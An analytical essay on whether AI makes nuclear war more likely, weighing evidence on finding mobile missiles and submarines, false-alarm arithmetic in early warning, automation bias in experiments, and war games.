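Much of the instability view depends on AI letting an attacker find forces that are now hidden. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in a 2023 book that more data won't reliably do this. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book. One is that the data may be wrong, because a sensor is faulty or the enemy planted false information. Analysts need a theory about which reports to ignore, and more data can't show whether the theory is right, since that data might be wrong too.

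Geist's other reason is that the computing needed can grow much faster than the data. Suppose a satellite spots 50 trucks, each of which is either a missile launcher or a decoy. There are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion a second would need 13 days to check them all, or more than 36 years if there were ten more trucks.

Nobody would search so crudely. Lin also points out that Geist's result applies only to the worst cases. Real battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computing. But that may not be enough for a government that wants to disarm a nuclear rival. If the government correctly identifies 57 of 60 launchers, the other three can still destroy cities.

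The hiding side can use AI too, and it starts with an advantage because it knows its own forces. It can test decoys against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess what it will face. Another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and tricks against radar. Lin cites the bomber as a precedent, since air forces responded to radar by jamming it and flying low. Horowitz also doubts that AI alone will expose missiles and submarines, as much because of physics as because of software.

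Geist is sceptical about only one mechanism. According to the catalogue summary of his *Deterrence under uncertainty*, he thinks AI could have a huge effect on strategic stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe. Deception that protects a submarine might also fool a warning system or persuade a president that an attack has begun. Lin has also warned, with Paul Slovic, that AI could help start a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information. He can consistently hold both views, because a leader may be too confused to aim a disarming strike but still frightened enough to launch.

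### What the Cold War suggests about technology

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge searched three Cold War cases for escalation caused by technology. Her article *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019) largely casts doubt on the idea that new technology is the main cause of escalation that would not otherwise have happened. In her view, leaders' political aims come first, and technology sometimes helps them escalate.

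South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* summarises one case, MC 48, a 1954 strategy under which NATO threatened massive nuclear retaliation while the technology for it was still rudimentary. As the technology improved, policymakers became more cautious about escalation. If technology had been driving the threats, the threats should have grown bolder as it improved.

This is useful evidence against simple technological determinism, but weak evidence about rare accidents. None of the cases ended in nuclear war, and the weapons of 1954 didn't include systems that recommended whether to use them. Talmadge (2023), in *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, points out that researchers are trying to measure how technology that doesn't exist yet affects a kind of war that hardly ever occurs. Her preliminary finding was that where technology and escalation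 were linked, policymakers had usually created the link on purpose. That is only partly comforting, because the automatic launch order in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment is such a deliberate link, and AI may make more of them possible.

The Cold War may also be a poor guide to other rivalries. South Asian Voices finds that Talmadge's argument fits Pakistan's 1999 operation at Kargil in Kashmir, which followed an old plan even though Pakistan had just tested nuclear weapons. But India and Pakistan are neighbours that clash repeatedly along a disputed border, so a modest technical improvement on one side could make striking first look more attractive than it did to the United States or the Soviet Union.

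### How better analysis could buy time

AI might make nuclear war less likely. If software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders have longer to decide, which Horowitz thinks could allow deliberate reasoning instead of a snap judgement. AI might also help a tired watch officer catch more errors. Nelson argues in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke* (2025) that some uses of new military technology could strengthen defences or make rivals less afraid of each other, particularly if arms control limits what weapons can do rather than how many there are.

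The earlier example of Belmar shows why the extra time matters. An alarm on a tense night was about equally likely to be true or false. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. If Belmar fires only when it is at least 80 per cent sure, it would have waited out all the old alarms but will fire on the new ones, including the rare false one, so more accurate warning has made an accidental war possible.

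The software may also save enough time to consult the separate radar, which is wrong one time in a hundred. If the radar shows nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 9 per cent and Belmar waits. So AI in early warning seems most likely to help if a government uses the minutes saved for an independent check, and it may not help at all if the government uses them to prepare its missiles.

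### Accidents in careful organisations

The most serious reply to Horowitz is that wanting a system to be safe doesn't make it safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Safety devices can make this worse by adding more parts that can interact. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many dangerous incidents behind an apparently excellent record. In *Historical Case Study*, Bennett counts thirteen occasions when a nuclear weapon came close to detonating by accident or without authority.

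In November 1979, American warning screens showed a simulated Soviet attack as a real one. The simulation was training material meant to make the crews safer, but it caused a false alarm, as Perrow might have predicted. Officers caught the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly and finding no missiles. Software that merges satellite and radar data, like the system the Pentagon is now seeking, could make such a check harder if officers no longer see each source separately.

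Horowitz accepts that the risk of adding complicated software depends heavily on why the Cold War passed without an accidental nuclear war. If the reason was mostly luck, adding such software is inherently risky, but if it was mostly skill, good training might keep the risk manageable.

Armed forces also accept more accidents than his argument suggests. Scharre reports in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Under schedule pressure, the team developing the V-22 aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. Scharre agrees with the sceptics that there is no AI arms race in the usual sense, since AI research took only about 0.7 per cent of the American defence budget in 2020, but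 he fears that belief in a race could still lead militaries to cut testing short.

In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) finds that AI is already reaching combat within months, sometimes before armed forces have written procedures for it. India deployed its Akashteer air-defence system this way in 2024. As a warning, she cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. Investigators concluded that the ship's radar and weapons system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread the information under stress. Nuclear forces are surely more cautious than most, but conventional forces can start a crisis that nuclear forces then have to manage.

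### Insecure states and small probabilities

Horowitz's reassurance applies mainly to states that already feel safe. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting. Russia has shown interest in an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that might wait for years near an enemy coast. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, warns that a state's efforts to protect a vulnerable arsenal could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear war. States that feel insecure would also be the least willing to sign an agreement to keep humans in control. One such state could therefore cause a catastrophe even if Horowitz is right about all the others.

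Even if AI changes the risk of war only slightly, the change can matter a great deal. If AI added one chance in a thousand each year of a war that killed 100 million people, it would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year. Better warning that lowered the risk by the same amount would prevent as many deaths, so the arithmetic is no reason to reject every military use of AI.

### What would count against the sceptics

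Ten years without nuclear war would, on its own, be weak evidence for the sceptical view. If the annual chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent, a decade without one would be about 90 per cent likely. If AI had doubled that chance to 2 per cent, such a decade would still be about 82 per cent likely.

Smaller events would be more informative. Horowitz's theory would be weaker if a state with a secure second-strike capability, such as the United States, gave software authority over nuclear launch or removed the people who check its warnings. If North Korea did so, the theory would still hold, but it would no longer be reassuring. Lindsay's argument would be weaker if AI systems repeatedly performed well in unfamiliar kinds of combat without constant human repair. Geist's would be weaker if realistic exercises showed that AI could find hidden forces even after the hiding side had used AI to adapt.

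A serious clash that began because leaders believed a faulty machine, when neither side had wanted to escalate, would count against Talmadge's view. A mistaken AI-assisted report came fairly close to starting such a clash in the spring of 2026, when it nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

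## Whether AI can find and destroy retaliatory forces

Much of the instability view rests on a prediction that AI will let an attacker destroy nuclear forces that are now safe because nobody can find them. An attacker that can prevent retaliation has a reason to strike first, and a government that expects such a strike has a reason to fire early. If the prediction is wrong, the view has to rely on false alarms, haste and misunderstanding, which are real dangers but don't give a calm and well-informed government a motive to attack. Geist's argument that AI also helps the side that hides is one reason to doubt the prediction, and there are more practical reasons too.

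### Accuracy and sensing before AI

The prediction is older than today's AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that the two traditional ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and concealment, were failing. They thought more accurate weapons had undercut the practice of hardening missiles in concrete silos, and a revolution in remote sensing had made it harder to conceal missiles by moving them around or sending them to sea.

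A standard formula shows why accuracy matters so much. Let R be the distance within which an explosion destroys a silo, and C the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²).

If R and C are both 200 metres, the chance is 50 per cent. If engineers halve C to 100 metres, it rises to 94 per cent. To get the same result with a bigger bomb, they would have to double R, which takes about eight times the explosive power.

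Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. A rival government could read their article as a reason to build more missiles.

Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that the article gave no technically valid basis for doubting the safety of American missile submarines. Their objection doesn't address the argument about other countries' silos and trucks. But if Snyder and Pelopidas are right, the United States threatens other arsenals much more than anyone threatens its own. The Ardia example suggested that such a one-sided advantage can also be dangerous, because the weaker country has more to fear from waiting.

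### What AI adds on land

Satellites already collect far more pictures than they used to. In the late 1980s, two French SPOT satellites could photograph a given place once a day. The company Planet now has 21 small satellites that do so six times a day on average, and plans to increase this to as many as 30 (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). Launch costs have also fallen, from about $65,000 per kilogram to low orbit on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket.

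In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said the United States probably has more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Machine learning is good at tasks like recognising a missile truck in a huge number of images, and training pictures are easy to get because China parades its launchers through Beijing.

AI could also combine clues that mean little separately. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) points out that a mobile launcher needs a guard force with its own vehicles, and usually a separate crew for the warhead, and that all these people have to talk to one another. A satellite might photograph a convoy at dawn, an aircraft might pick up the guards' radios at noon, and a hacked security camera might record the same trucks an hour later. Software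 that matched the three in minutes could give an attacker a track of the launcher's movements, while a team of analysts might take a day, by which time the launcher could have moved. Drones could then watch the launcher almost continuously, if they survived over enemy territory.

Armed forces have been working for years on using AI to find and destroy retaliatory forces. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), the United States, China and Russia all use the hunt for mobile missiles as a model for combining AI with cyber operations and data analysis.

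### What a disarming strike would need

Suppose Belmar has 100 mobile launchers. Ardia locates each one with probability q and destroys a launcher it has located with probability k. The expected number of survivors is

100(1 − qk).

If q is 0.5 and k is 0.8, 60 launchers survive. If better sensors and software raise q to 0.95, and better weapons raise k to 0.9, 14 or 15 survive. That is a large improvement for Ardia, but it still falls far short of disarming Belmar. The chance of destroying all 100 launchers is qk to the 100th power, which is tiny even at these higher values.

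| q | k | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 10, if Belmar has only 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 60 | Practically zero | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 14.5 | About 1 in 6 million | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2 | 13% | 82% |

Ardia needs a qk of about 0.993 for even odds of destroying all 100 launchers, but only about 0.933 if there are ten. A small arsenal is therefore much more vulnerable to the same technology, which matters most for countries such as North Korea. Few leaders would start a nuclear war on even odds, though. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 100, Ardia would need a qk of about 0.9999, or one failure in ten thousand attempts.

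Submarines make the task harder. In the first example, Belmar also had two at sea, with 20 missiles each. If Ardia had a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, it would still have a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one and facing its 60 warheads, even after a perfect campaign on land.

### When failures are shared

The formula for the probability of destroying every launcher assumes that the outcome for each launcher is independent of the others. Real outcomes would be correlated, which changes the probability a great deal.

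If qk is 0.9 and outcomes are independent, ten of the 100 launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 1 in 38,000. If everything instead depends on whether one piece of software can detect launchers despite Belmar's camouflage, Ardia has a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 and a 10 per cent chance of destroying none. The average is still ten survivors, but complete success is far more likely, and so is complete disaster, which was practically impossible when outcomes were independent.

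A defender can create this kind of link by accident. If every crew uses the same model of radio or hides in the same kind of tunnel, an attacker that learns to detect one crew can find them all. The simplest shared weakness is keeping launchers at their bases. Pimpale (2026) stresses in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, and he covers the point at greater length in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, published on his own website. If a hundred launchers are parked at ten bases, an attacker has only ten targets to hit, and it can look up their locations.

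An attacker has shared weaknesses too. Ten minutes of warning could send all the launchers out of their bases. One jammed satellite network, or one bad assumption in the training data, could spoil the whole attack. As Winter-Levy points out, the attacker can't rehearse against the real target. Ardia could practise on its own trucks, disguised as Belmar's, but the exercise would include only the tricks Ardia already knew about, so a leader told that q was 0.99 would have good reason to ask how it had been measured.

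### Hitting a launcher that keeps moving

An attacker can know where a launcher is without knowing where it will be when the weapon arrives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes this one of its main objections, because an attacker has to track many launchers at once, send their positions to its forces and then wait for the weapons to arrive.

If the warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive and the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its starting point at impact, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers across 30 square kilometres, Ardia needs about 42 warheads to cover that area. For 100 launchers it needs 4,200, far more than any country is thought to have deployed on its long-range missiles and bombers today. A missile from a submarine near the coast might take 15 minutes,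 in which case Ardia would need ten or eleven warheads per launcher, still more than a thousand in total.

These figures assume that Ardia sees the launcher at the moment it fires. With six satellite passes a day, the last picture might be four hours old, and the launcher could be 160 kilometres away. Thirty evenly spaced passes a day would cut the longest wait to 48 minutes and the distance to 32 kilometres. Roads, rivers and mountains would make the search area smaller than a circle of that radius, and software with road data could shrink it much further. Winter-Levy thinks AI might reduce by orders of magnitude the area an attacker has to bombard.

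AI does not shorten a ballistic missile's flight, and a mobile launcher can move before the warhead arrives. The delay would matter much less if the attacker could watch the launcher throughout the flight and redirect the weapon, but most ballistic warheads can't be redirected. Armed drones already loitering nearby could follow the launcher and strike it, if they carried enough explosive and nobody shot them down first. I suspect such weapons would endanger mobile missiles more than another improvement in image recognition would.

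Defenders have cheap countermeasures. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Foreign Affairs, 2025) suggests that Russia and China could cover roads with nets, build decoys, send fewer radio signals or drive their launchers faster. Doubling the speed quadruples the area an attacker has to cover. Decoys work even against excellent tracking. If Belmar adds 300 convincing decoys to its 100 launchers, and Ardia has weapons for only 200 targets, half the launchers will survive on average even if Ardia knows where all 400 vehicles are and never misses.

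MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that existing research vastly underestimates how hard it is to track mobile missiles, because it assumes that crews will operate their launchers badly. Some crews surely will. A country that has practised dispersal only twice in ten years, for example, may not do it well in a crisis.

### Finding submarines

At sea, too, an attacker's best chance of finding submarines is to combine weak signals. Sonar picks up sound, magnetic detectors respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar might detect the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Software could compare all three, and underwater drones could investigate a possible detection. Sensors laid across a narrow passage, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines heading for the open ocean.

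This has partly happened before. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on periods between the 1960s and the 1980s when the American navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people usually acknowledge. Soviet boats were noisy, a flaw that a navy can be slow to discover, and they had to pass through that same gap. In his view the United States never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, but the history is a warning against assuming that submarines are safe because they are underwater.

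Submarines are hard to find today, largely because seawater blocks radar and nearly all radio. Searchers therefore depend on sound, which bends and fades in complicated ways and can be masked by shipping noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. An underwater drone small enough to build in large numbers has room for only a small battery, so it can't go far or stay out long. It also struggles to report what it finds, because radio barely carries underwater and a loud acoustic message would give it away. Horowitz thinks that monitoring even British or Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI.

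Countries can also defend their submarines. Winter-Levy mentions playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy. Russia and China can keep their submarines in guarded waters near home, where their own sensors would help them find intruders. He cites Tom Stefanick, who has studied possible moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

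### The case that a large lead could be enough

Most assessments from 2025 and 2026 agree that large, varied arsenals will survive for now. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably hold, and Horowitz leans toward the same view. SIPRI's analysts expect smaller forces to be the vulnerable ones.

Pimpale disagrees about the 2030s. He imagines that either the United States or China gets well ahead in AI and uses it to design and build weapons much more cheaply. That country would attack without warning in peacetime, when the other side's launchers are in garrison, its bombers are on the ground and only a few of its submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from close offshore could arrive in under ten minutes, but he thinks the target's leaders would need at least 15 to understand the attack and order a response. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could be ready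 in two to five years. He assesses only whether such an attack is technically possible, not whether a government would launch it.

Missile defence is essential to Pimpale's plan, because some weapons will survive a first strike. He credits the United States with 44 interceptors today, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If 14 missiles survived, the defender could fire three interceptors at each, and about 1.3 missiles would get through on average. If 60 survived, about 36 would get through. This defence is therefore valuable only after a very good first strike. The calculation favours the defender, since it ignores decoys and assumes one warhead per missile. Pimpale proposes a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in space.

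I find this the weakest part of Pimpale's case. A country can't easily hide 100,000 interceptors, even if it says they are something else. A suspicious rival could send its launchers out on patrol and keep more submarines at sea without any help from AI. Pimpale replies that the leader in AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the other side could invent the next. This may be true of electronics and software, but it's less persuasive when the countermeasure is driving launchers out of a garage.

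His scenario also fits awkwardly with the instability view, because he thinks a strike is most feasible without warning in calm times, when nobody is afraid. In the crises that the instability view describes, the launchers would already have left their garrisons, and the attacker would have to track them after all.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry more that AI could improve faster than a threatened state can adapt, leaving its forces actually vulnerable for a time. Rivals have time to notice a navy filling an ocean with sensors, but they might see no outward sign that a state has better software for reading the intelligence it already collects.

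### How many survivors are enough

These calculations don't settle how many weapons must survive to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think a few are enough. On this view, destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would achieve nothing useful, since the other 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes an optimistic school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough.

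American policy has long followed a different idea, damage limitation, which is that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. A government that thinks this way has reason to want a q of 0.95 even though it will never reach 0.9999, and it may hope that this will make rivals take its threats more seriously.

The disagreement is about politics more than technology. In peacetime I think the academics are probably right, because no ordinary dispute is worth losing two cities. In a crisis, a leader convinced that war was coming anyway would be comparing the loss of two cities with the loss of twenty, and reducing the number of surviving launchers from 60 to 14 would then matter.

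### Why fear may do the damage anyway

An attacker has to be nearly certain of success before it acts, but worry is enough to make a defender prepare. Each side also has good reason to assume the worst about what it doesn't know. Ardia's planners should suppose that Belmar has decoys they haven't noticed, and Belmar's should suppose that Ardia has software they haven't heard of. If both are prudent, Ardia won't attack, but Belmar will still prepare for an attack.

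Some of those preparations, such as nets and decoys, are fairly harmless. Building more warheads costs money and alarms neighbouring states, and SIPRI's analysts already attribute part of China's build-up to worries of this kind. Dispersing launchers protects them, but it puts nuclear weapons on public roads, and Winter-Levy notes that driving them faster makes accidents more likely. Dispersal can also look like preparation for an attack, since a state planning to strike first would want its launchers out of their bases.

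Loosening control is the worst of these choices. If radio messages give a launcher away, or a cyberattack might stop the order from arriving, the obvious solution is to let the crew decide whether to launch. Suppose Belmar gives 100 crews this power and each has one chance in 100,000 a year of launching by mistake or without permission. The chance of at least one such launch is about one in 1,000 a year, or 2 per cent over two decades. Belmar would run this risk even if Ardia's tracking system had never worked. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the danger is greatest in states with fewer resources and less experience with nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

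Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect states to take high-risk steps to preserve their ability to strike if much more general AI seems to threaten it. Boasts about AI could prompt such steps as easily as real technical advances. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise American officials to be careful about describing AI as a decisive wonder weapon, which is easy to do and probably worthwhile.

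### What would settle it

The most useful measurement would come from an exercise in which a state hunted its own launchers. The launcher crews would have several weeks, decoys, permission to cheat and a rough knowledge of how the tracking software worked. The exercise should report the share of launchers that were still inside a weapon's destructive radius when it would have landed, not the share photographed at some point during the day. It should also count how many weapons the attacker would have wasted on decoys, and record whether the attacker's failures came one at a time or all together. If the share of launchers inside the radius stayed above 99 per cent after the crews had adapted, that would suggest Lieber and Press are right about mobile missiles, while a fall to half whenever the crews changed their habits would suggest they are wrong.

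For submarines, the equivalent measure is how long a sensor network can continuously track a quiet one in the open ocean, and how many it can track at once. A single detection in a strait is weak evidence that a network can do either.

States would keep all these results secret, so outsiders have to judge by what governments build. Some warning signs would be hard to miss, such as radar satellites that pass over every few minutes, long-range weapons that can change target in flight, underwater drones that last for months, or thousands of interceptors. Horowitz says he would worry more if advances in AI came with faster progress than most experts expect in batteries, communications, and the speed and endurance of strike weapons. These signs would not reveal a sudden improvement in software. A rival might learn of one only from a spy, or by noticing that American aircraft repeatedly appeared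 wherever it moved its launchers.

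## Whether automation makes people escalate

A frightened government becomes more dangerous if its officers trust a machine too much or act on its advice too quickly. People who hold the instability view expect officers to do both. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction on students, cadets, soldiers and former ministers, and three recent wars provide some evidence from combat. Very little of this evidence concerns nuclear decisions, and the best-known nuclear case is more than forty years old.

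### Petrov and the arithmetic of a warning

In 1983, Soviet satellites misidentified sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the alert registered at the system's highest confidence level. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, the rules required Stanislav Petrov to pass the alert up the chain of command immediately, but he reported a malfunction instead. He later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that colleagues trained to follow orders would have raised the alarm.

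The Irregular Warfare Center thinks Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had reported the alarm as real. That seems too strong, because his superiors could have checked with the radar stations, as he did. We know that one officer doubted the machine, but we don't know how many others would have, or what Soviet leaders would have done with a false report.

Petrov's doubt made statistical sense. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and the warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. In a million days we would expect one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and ten false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven, or 9 per cent, would be real.

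Now suppose a crisis has raised the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000. A million such days would bring about 1,000 attacks and still only ten false alarms, so the same alarm would mean a 99 per cent chance of attack. In general, if a is the chance of attack before the alarm, d the share of attacks detected and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, the chance that an alarm is real is

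d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a)).

Nobody knows the chance of an attack or the warning system's false-alarm rate very well. If leaders think the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 when it is really one in a million, a warning could make them 99 per cent sure they are under attack when the real probability is 9 per cent. Intelligence software that exaggerates a rival's hostility could therefore cause a disaster even if the warning system worked as well as promised.

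A rate of one false alarm in 100,000 days, or one every 274 years, is also very optimistic. The American warning system produced two serious false alarms within seven months, in November 1979 and June 1980. The rate may rise further in a crisis, when both sides move forces and jam each other's sensors.

| False alarms occur on | Chance that an alarm is real on a quiet day | Chance that it is real in the crisis |
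|---|---|---|
| One day in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| One day in 100,000 | 9% | 99% |
| One day in a million | 50% | 99.9% |

Better AI might make each alarm more informative by reducing false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 99.9 to 100 per cent would hardly matter, because almost all the doubt about whether an alarm is real comes from false alarms. AI in the warning system also couldn't show leaders how likely an attack was before the alarm, which depends mostly on politics.

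Engineers would find it hard to check that the software was as good as its makers claimed. To be 95 per cent confident that false alarms occur on no more than one day in 100,000, they would have to run the system for about 300,000 days, or 820 years, without a false alarm. They could replay old satellite recordings instead, but these include only the kinds of cloud and sunlight that the satellites have already encountered.

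Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) expresses the same hope as Horowitz, that AI in early warning could give leaders longer to decide. Much of that benefit depends on whether officers keep checking the machine's warnings. Suppose they catch 90 of every 100 false alarms, so that 10 reach the country's leaders. If new software halves the false alarms to 50, but officers trust it more and catch only 70 per cent of them, 15 reach the leaders. The system as a whole then performs worse, even though the software has improved. Horowitz warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a country that trusted the software completely might also cut the number of watch officers or remove them altogether.

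### How readily people trust a machine

The classic experiment on automation bias suggests that people may check much less once they have a machine to rely on. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students carry out a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments, and some also had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The researchers told the students that the instruments were always right but the computer was occasionally wrong.

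Students with a computer responded to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without one responded to 97 per cent of those events. When the computer recommended something that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. They were new to the task and had nothing at stake, so these rates are a poor guide to how a trained missile-warning crew would perform, although professional pilots made similar errors in related simulator studies.

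UC Merced's *Study* (2024) reports that about two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions. The researchers had warned them that the robot's abilities were limited, and its advice was random.

Knowledge of AI seems to help, though perhaps not at first. In 2022 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could change their answer after getting advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the sample included few experts.

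Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong and a careful look at the aircraft would have shown this, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. The study's headline figures, 3.9 and 9 per cent, seem to be lower because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

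The cadets also responded to evidence of quality, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that an adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference. This is sensible behaviour for an officer, but it helps only if the information about testing is true. A ministry that exaggerated how well it had tested a system would mislead these cadets more than people who ignored such claims.

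Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion, or distrust of machines. This figure probably overstates the distrust. The study counts 516 trials in which cadets received correct AI advice. That is about the total expected if 236 people each played five easy rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

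Their evidence on overreliance is more useful, but it has limits. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, by which time chatbots had become common. They were also better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, though the adjusted comparison accounts for this. The experiment couldn't test whether people miss a problem when a machine doesn't alert them to it, which is one of the two errors Skitka's students often made.

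*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a more realistic system, closely copied from an AI system used in real military targeting. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. They tended to distrust the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike was likely to harm many civilians. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this distrust and made people weigh the advice more carefully. Simulations by the Australian Army Research Centre similarly suggest that people sometimes disregard an AI tool's data.

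Trained personnel therefore seem less gullible than Skitka's students, at least in a study. A tired officer who is approving the eightieth target of a night shift while a commander asks for more may well behave differently.

Distrusting a machine can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew, in their account, rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system. In Iraq in 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery instead trusted their system when it classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile, and they shot the aircraft down, killing both men on board. Overreliance pushes people towards war only when the machine overstates the threat. If a screen wrongly shows no missiles, an officer who trusts it may fail to warn her country, but she won't start a war by mistake.

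### War games with human players

The experiments above test single judgements about a target or an instrument. War games can show what groups of people do in a crisis, but they usually provide far fewer independent observations.

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a game set in a future confrontation in East Asia, with autonomous systems in wide use. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to show resolve. The instability view predicts this result, but the game's designers had to decide how the machines would behave, so the game is better evidence of how people might react to very fast machines than of how fast a real war would be.

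Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming research at the Hoover Institution, has much more data, although her game is about a cyber weapon rather than AI. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, she created it in 2018, and groups that included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers have played it 115 times. Her 2023 article with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reports on 580 players. Some groups had a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own command system was vulnerable to one.

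Players who feared for their own command system didn't rush to use nuclear weapons first. This counts against the simplest version of the instability view, in which fear leads straight to a first strike. But their vulnerability encouraged some to automate or to delegate launch authority in advance. Players who had the cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because they became more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

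Players were told that the weapon's effects were uncertain, but Schneider recalls in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that they "wished away the uncertainty" because they wanted a way out of a hopeless situation. Those who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most likely to use the weapon and to attack nuclear arsenals. She expects AI to inspire similar overconfidence, especially in young soldiers and inexperienced leaders. That is plausible and fits the first of Horowitz's stages of trust, but Schneider's game doesn't test it. The West Point results are mildly encouraging about young soldiers, but the effect on an inexperienced president remains untested.

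A game that does concern AI produced a mixed result. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led a fictional country whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. Researchers randomly divided them into a group that knew how much AI the rival used and a group that didn't. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a rival's AI and provides little evidence about how they handle advice from their own AI.

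The groups didn't differ significantly in how they combined diplomacy with military pressure, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The players who didn't know about the rival's AI probed more at the start, choosing medium-strength responses 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the informed group. After the rival struck their satellites, radars and airfields, they also favoured significantly heavier conventional attacks, and some argued that hitting harder would end the war sooner. The informed players limited their strikes, partly to leave the rival a way out.

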